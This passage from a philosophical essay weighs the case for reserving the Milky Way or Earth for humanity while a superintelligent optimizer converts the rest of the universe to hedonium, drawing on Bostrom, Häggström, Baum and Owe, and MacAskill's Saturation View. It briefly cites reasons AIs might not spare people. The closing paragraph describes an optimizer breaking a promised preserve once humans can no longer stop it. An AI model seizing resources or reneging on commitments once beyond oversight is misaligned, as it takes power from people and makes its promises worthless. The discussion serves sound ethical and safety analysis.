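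The more serious objections to a long reflection are about whether it would work, rather than how many galaxies it would lose. Hanson calls it "a spectacularly bad idea". According to the EA Forum's entry *Long reflection*, the measures that reduce the risk of extinction may settle some of the questions the reflection is meant to leave open. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress for so long could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. The reader who preferred to reflect during expansion adds that long chains of reasoning go wrong when nobody can test them against experience. If any of these objections is right, a thousand years of reflection could leave people with worse values than they started with, even if the delay put only a small share of galaxies out of reach.

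### Speed against the chance of success

Bostrom argued from his 2003 estimates that a utilitarian should care mainly about whether expansion ever happens, rather than how soon it starts, because a delay loses a little of the future while extinction loses all of it. On his numbers, reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

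Ord reaches the same conclusion with his own rate. If $P$ is the chance of success and a delay of $\tau$ years raises it by $\Delta P$, the delay is worthwhile when

$$\frac{\Delta P}{P} > \frac{\tau}{5.5 \times 10^9}$$

If the chance of success is 50 percent, raising it to 50.0001 percent justifies waiting 11,000 years. Ord thinks that even a delay of tens of millions of years may not matter much if it noticeably improves the odds, the speed of travel or the quality of what people do when they arrive.

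Waiting can also lower the chance of success, and a year that lowers it by one part in 5 billion does as much harm as losing three galaxies. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, or roughly 0.2 percent a year. A year at that level of risk does as much expected harm as ten million years of cosmic expansion. Even a risk of one in a million per year would do more than 5,000 times as much expected harm as a year's loss of galaxies. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate at which safety work reduces the risk of launching has fallen to the yearly background risk. The model leaves out the loss of galaxies, but including it would make almost no difference.

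Nobody can measure the chance of success even to one part in a hundred, let alone one part in 5 billion, so nobody can use the argument to work out how long to wait. But it seems to show that the loss of galaxies is a poor reason to hurry, and that the decision should depend on whether waiting makes people safer.

Another assumption is that the optimizer is patient. One that discounts the future by one part in a billion per year would place little value on most of the universe, since half of the reachable galaxies take more than 30 billion years to reach even at light speed. It would value the whole expansion about as much as 20 million galaxies available immediately. The Milky Way would then make up at least one part in 20 million of the total value, a thousand times its share for a patient optimizer. With a discount of one part in 100,000 per year, the Milky Way would make up nearly all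 of the value. Redwood Research lists impatience among the reasons why AIs might not spare people even when they would lose very little by doing so. Another reason it lists is an industrial race between several AIs that fail to coordinate, where each would lose a substantial part of its resources by slowing down.

Delay may also harm people alive today, who could die before superintelligence arrives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of existing people. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence could extend the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 1,400. Building it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent. When Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, the best delay is usually less than ten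 years, though it can be longer if the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. In his reply, *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent" under present circumstances.

By this standard, a four-month delay is a large loss, because about 20 million people would die in that time, while the optimizer would lose only one average galaxy. Those deaths are a reason not to delay the medicine that a superintelligence could provide, which doesn't depend on launching probes. If people had a safe superintelligence and a cure for aging, they could put off expansion for a thousand years and still be alive to see it begin.

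## Whether a tiny fraction is a small moral loss

A preserve of one galaxy would be between $5 \times 10^{-11}$ and $10^{-9}$ of the affectable universe, depending on the unit. Bostrom inferred that the moral loss would be tiny too, measuring it as a fraction of the total. Häggström argued in 2014 that the total is irrelevant.

### Häggström's objection

Häggström imagines Bostrom doing the final bit of programming before a superintelligence starts. Bostrom can choose a universe that is all hedonium or the same universe with people living in the Milky Way, and he chooses the preserve. The argument that this is terribly wrong has four steps:

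1. The choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way.
2. What happens elsewhere is the same either way, so it has no bearing on which option is better.
3. Within the Milky Way, the choice is between perhaps $10^{24}$ thriving beings and $10^{45}$ even happier ones, for a comparable length of time.
4. Nobody who places great weight on morality would knowingly give up that much good.

If the argument is right, choosing the preserve would be worse than every other immoral act ever committed on Earth, by many orders of magnitude. Häggström shares Bostrom's intuitive preference for the preserve, though, and doesn't know whether he would choose it or the hedonium. He admits that he might give in to the argument from fractions. He objects only to Bostrom's claim that choosing the preserve is consistent with placing great weight on morality.

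Häggström supports the second step by suggesting that pointing to all the hedonium elsewhere may be as misguided as excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive and well. The fractions are similar in the two cases. One death among 8.1 billion people is a loss of $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ of the population, and the Milky Way has about $10^{-10}$ of the stars in the affectable universe. Anyone who considers the loss of a galaxy negligible because the fraction is so small has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to a murder.

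One explanation is that murder has a victim, while failing to create hedonium does not. *Population Ethics*, a survey on utilitarianism.net, describes *person-affecting views*, on which we have no reason to add happy lives to the world for their own sake. On such a view, setting aside the preserve is no moral loss, while the all-hedonium plan kills eight billion people. But the optimizer would then have no reason to fill the other galaxies either. Bostrom proposed the preserve for the case where hedonistic utilitarianism is true, and under that theory the absence of a pleasure is the same loss whether or not there is anyone who would have felt it.

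### How much one galaxy could hold

Häggström's numbers are only illustrations. By Bostrom's estimate of $10^{25}$ uploads per star, the Milky Way could run $10^{36}$ minds at a time. If hedonium minds use as much power as uploads, using the galaxy as a preserve for ten billion people would forgo practically all of those minds. Over ten billion years, with a century for each life, the loss comes to $10^{44}$ lives, or about $10^{33}$ times the number of people ever born.

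The loss would be smaller if people filled the preserve with uploads of their own. The preserve would then hold as many minds as in the hedonium plan, and the loss would be the difference in happiness. If hedonium produced twice as much pleasure per watt as the uploads, the loss would be half of the pleasure the galaxy could have held, and if it produced a thousand times as much, the loss would be 99.9 percent.

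None of these figures depends on how many other galaxies there are, so the second step implies that someone who keeps the Milky Way for people when there are 17.5 billion galaxies should also keep it if it is the only one. This is a strange consequence for Bostrom's side, because nothing would be left for moral ends, and it would be hard to call that placing great weight on morality. Giving away the other galaxies isn't strong evidence of moral commitment either, if people's wants level off so early that they would have no use for those galaxies.

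### When value doesn't add up

Let $M$ be what happens in the Milky Way and $R$ what happens everywhere else. The second step follows if the value of the universe is a sum:

$$V = f(M) + g(R)$$

The loss from a preserve is then $f(\text{hedonium}) - f(\text{preserve})$, which doesn't depend on $R$. Bostrom's fraction is this difference divided by the total, so it shrinks as the universe gets bigger, although the difference stays the same.

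Philosophers call a theory *separable* if adding the same unaffected population to two outcomes never changes which is better. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by William MacAskill based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, reports a proof by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson that, given some standard technical assumptions, the only separable theories are total utilitarianism and its close relatives. These relatives count only well-being above some critical level. Rejecting Häggström's second step in this way therefore means giving up the theory that made the preserve necessary.

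Suppose value rises with the logarithm of the number of galaxies, $V = \ln N$. Losing one galaxy out of 17.5 billion then lowers value by about $1/N$, or $5.7 \times 10^{-11}$, while losing one of only two galaxies lowers it by 0.69, which is 12 billion times as much. Bostrom's argument needs a theory like this, in which equal percentage losses matter equally. But if the same rule applied to people, a murder today would be only an eighth as bad as one when a billion people were alive. Defending the preserve this way therefore means accepting the excuse for murder that Häggström considers absurd.

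The average view, on which only average well-being matters, makes the loss smaller still. The affectable universe could run about $10^{46}$ hedonium minds at a time. Removing $10^{36}$ of them would leave the average unchanged, and adding ten billion people with neutral lives would lower it by one part in $10^{36}$. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* notes that under average utilitarianism, an improvement can count as smaller even when it affects vastly more individuals. One hedonium mind would give the same average as $10^{46}$ of them, so an optimizer maximizing the average would have little reason to leave Earth.

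Under these theories, whether it is good to create a happy life could also depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, or on how many aliens there are beyond the affectable universe. If those aliens far outnumber any population we could create, even a curved value function is almost straight over the range we can influence. Each galaxy we filled would then add about the same small amount of value, so the curve would no longer give us a reason to treat the last galaxy differently from the first.

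Total utilitarianism has trouble with large universes too. If the universe already contains infinite well-being, the sum is infinite with or without a preserve, so the fraction lost is undefined. Häggström looks only at the difference the preserve makes, which still gives an answer.

### Copies and variety

The Saturation View is a more careful attempt to make value level off. It can be pictured as a color wheel on which each point is a possible kind of experience. Each good experience adds value at its own point and the points nearby, but the value at any point has an upper limit. A universe of identical blissful minds adds as much value as possible in one small region and none elsewhere. In a toy version with nine regions, such a universe can score at most 6, while a varied one can approach 9.

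This view can count the murder as a large loss and the preserve as a small one. Forethought suggests that brightness might stay nearly proportional to well-being until there are perhaps $10^{36}$ similar experiences. Only about $10^{11}$ people have ever lived, so each death still loses almost the full value of a life, however many others survive. Hedonium minds are far past that point, so the last $10^{44}$ of $10^{54}$ nearly identical lives add very little.

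Suppose $x$ copies of one kind of life have the value $x/(x+H)$, where $H$ is the number of copies that gives half the maximum value. If $N$ is much larger than $H$, giving up $G$ of $N$ copies loses about $GH/N^2$. People in the preserve are a rare kind of life, so $P$ of them add about $P/H$. With $H = 10^{36}$, giving up the Milky Way's hedonium loses $10^{-28}$ of value, while a population of ten billion lasting ten billion years includes $10^{18}$ lives and adds $10^{-18}$. The preserve then makes the universe better, even if a human life contains one-millionth as much well-being as a hedonium life. The result depends heavily on $H$, which nobody can measure. If $H$ is above $10^{41}$, the preserve makes the universe slightly worse.

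But an optimizer that accepted this view would not make a universe of hedonium. It would create as many kinds of good lives as it could, possibly including lives very much like ours. MacAskill adds in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* that even a great diversity of lives derived from humans might achieve only a small part of the possible value, because it would leave out everything alien to us. The view gives a good reason not to fill the universe with hedonium, but it doesn't show that people need a galaxy.

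This view also has problems. It implies that replacing copies of the best life with different, slightly worse lives can make the universe better even though nobody benefits, an objection MacAskill credits to Elliott Thornley. If suffering saturates in the same way, adding more of it to a universe that already has a great deal makes that universe almost no worse. Forethought calls the handling of very bad worlds the strongest argument against the view. And in an infinite, varied universe, every kind of experience may already exist infinitely often. A reader of MacAskill's replies objects that nothing we do could then add any value. The draft's best answer is to let further copies add infinitesimal amounts of value, which would break ties between otherwise equal worlds.

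### The proportion of what is possible

Another reply is to keep total utilitarianism but judge an outcome by the proportion of attainable value it achieves, though this rescaling alone does not change which outcomes are better. A universe with a preserve would score 99.9999999 percent or better. But Forethought points out that multiplying all of a theory's numbers by a positive constant does not change its rankings, so a total utilitarian can score the best outcome at 100 percent and still prefer it to the preserve.

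The reply works only if the proportion itself determines how wrong a choice is. In that case, losing the Milky Way would become ten times as bad if astronomers found that the affectable universe contained a tenth as many galaxies. This makes the wrongness of an act depend on distant facts that the act doesn't change, which conflicts with Häggström's second step, just as bounded value does. The feeling that one galaxy in 17.5 billion hardly matters may also be the same mistake people make in surveys, where their willingness to pay for charity often barely responds to the number of people it helps.

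Fractions have a clear meaning when the outcome is uncertain. If the worst outcome has a value of zero, an outcome worth 99 percent of the best one is as good as a gamble with a 99 percent chance of the best and a 1 percent chance of the worst. Bostrom's fraction is therefore the right number for deciding whether a preserve is worth a given improvement in the odds. Häggström's programmer doesn't face a gamble, because both options are certain to work.

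### The Earth-Cosmos Binary

The preserve might also contain something valuable that no other galaxy could. One can raise this objection to Häggström's third step, the comparison between the two populations, while still treating value as additive. Baum and Owe discuss the possibility in *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (2022), as part of a more general proposal than Bostrom's. Baum has since published an article with the same title in the journal *Futures* (2026).

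The 2022 preprint begins with a genie that grants humanity one wish. The genie can do anything physics allows but can't do its own moral reasoning. Baum and Owe suggest preserving Earth and "some surrounding vicinity" for humans and other life from Earth, and rearranging everything else to produce as much moral value as possible. They leave open where the boundary runs, what the genie should maximize, and what happens inside the preserve. Hedonism is one candidate for the goal, which could also combine several values, such as happiness and biodiversity.

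The main argument is that two moral intuitions conflict and that the structure of the universe lets us satisfy both almost completely. We have reason to make things as good as possible, but also to keep what already exists and not to demand that people give up their lives and everyone they love. Earth, or even the whole Milky Way, is such a small part of the universe that leaving it alone would take very little from those who want to optimize the rest.

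Baum and Owe take seriously the opposing argument that, if it is good to turn a desert into a forest because the forest contains more life, it should be good to turn Earth into something better still. They also reject favoring humans merely because they are human. They grant that a preserve is suboptimal for someone who cares only about optimization, and they say they cannot definitively reject this position. They find the case for a preserve strong but not conclusive.

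A preserve could still be the best outcome, and involve no sacrifice, if keeping Earth as it is has more value in itself than the hedonium that the same matter could make. It might, because Earth's living things share a history of billions of years that a copy in another galaxy would not have. Hedonistic utilitarians cannot accept this argument, since they value history only for the pleasure it causes. Even for people who accept it, the argument supports only a small preserve, because the history took place on Earth and has very little to do with the galaxy's other 100 billion stars.

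Some variants in the preprint would take more from the optimizer than preserving the Milky Way would. Baum and Owe suggest preserving other inhabited places too. If one star in a million needed protection, the protected share would be 10,000 times the Milky Way's. Another variant divides the universe outside the preserve among several moral views. With two equal shares, each view could lose half of the value it cares about.

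### Whether a smaller preserve answers the objection

Since Baum and Owe leave the boundary open, we can ask whether Häggström's objection would still apply to a preserve the size of the solar system. The table shows how many hedonium minds, at 40 watts each, the optimizer could run on the power it leaves to ten billion people.

| Power left to ten billion people | Minds given up at a time | Minds given up per person |
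|---|---|---|
| Today's average use | $6 \times 10^{11}$ | 60 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | $5 \times 10^{15}$ | 500,000 |
| The Sun | $10^{25}$ | $10^{15}$ |
| The Milky Way | $10^{36}$ | $10^{26}$ |

Reserving only the solar system reduces the loss by a factor of $10^{11}$, but it still gives up about $10^{14}$ times as many minds as there have ever been people. Häggström's argument applies equally to this preserve, to the sunlight reaching the Earth, and even to the energy people use today, which could run 60 blissful minds for each of us. A theory on which only the best action is permissible rules out any preserve, however small.

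Size matters a great deal to everyone else. Most people think we may favor our own lives and families to some extent, even when we could do more good for strangers. Someone might accept that humanity's survival justifies giving up 60 possible minds per person, or perhaps 500,000, and still find $10^{26}$ per person outrageous. If ten billion people would be almost as happy with a few stars as with a galaxy, reserving the other stars gives up nearly all of the $10^{36}$ minds for almost no benefit. Häggström's objection is therefore much stronger against reserving a galaxy than against reserving a solar system, though it refutes neither on its own terms.

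### When a preserve pays for itself

The objection assumes that the superintelligence will work and that nobody can stop it. Before that point, as Bostrom argued, offering a preserve could make a good outcome more likely. Let $p$ be the chance of a good outcome without a preserve, $\Delta p$ the amount by which a preserve raises it, and $s$ the share it takes. If life inside the preserve counts for nothing, the preserve has the higher expected value when

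$$(p + \Delta p)(1-s) > p$$

which for a small share means

$$\frac{\Delta p}{p} > s$$

With a share of $5 \times 10^{-11}$ and a 50 percent chance of success, the preserve has to raise that chance by only one in 40 billion. If the share is measured by starlight, the required increase is one in two billion. If rivals confined the optimizer to the smallest domain that Hanson and colleagues consider, the Milky Way could contain $5 \times 10^{-5}$ of the domain's stars, and the chance would have to rise from 50 to 50.0025 percent. A preserve of 10 percent would have to raise the chance to about 55.6 percent.

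Improving the quality of the outcome would make up for the loss just as improving its odds would. Forethought suggests that the value of the future may be several factors multiplied together, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In that model, raising one factor from 0.5 to 0.500000001 gains 40 times as much value as reserving the Milky Way loses.

Nobody can measure changes this small, and a preserve could also lower the chance of success, for instance if its inhabitants later interfered with the optimizer. But there is good reason to expect a large improvement. Baum and Owe warn that disagreement about what to do with the universe could lead to war, and the world had about 13,400 nuclear weapons when they wrote. If a preserve prevented a civilization-ending war in one case in a million, it would gain at least a thousand times what it loses.

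Baum and Owe also see the preserve as a hedge. If the machine misunderstood its instructions and filled the universe with worthless smiley faces, life on Earth would at least survive. By total utilitarian standards, this benefit is usually too small to justify the preserve by itself. Let $q$ be the chance that optimization fails completely while the preserve survives. The preserve gains from hedging alone only if

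$$h > (1-q)v$$

where $h$ and $v$ are again the value per unit of resources in human hands and in the optimizer's. The share cancels out, because a small preserve loses little but also saves little. If people produce half as much value as the optimizer would, the chance of failure has to be more than 50 percent. If ten billion people occupy a galaxy that could have held $10^{36}$ equally happy minds, failure has to be all but certain. Hedging is more attractive to someone who thinks that losing everything people now value would be especially terrible.

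Häggström's programmer acts after everyone else has made their choices, so keeping a preserve can no longer improve the odds. If people had agreed to the project because it included a preserve, a utilitarian programmer could delete the preserve at the last moment and produce more pleasure. An optimizer built only to maximize pleasure would have the same reason to take the Milky Way once people could no longer stop it. Promising a preserve therefore improves the odds only if people can check, before they agree, that the machine's goals include keeping it.
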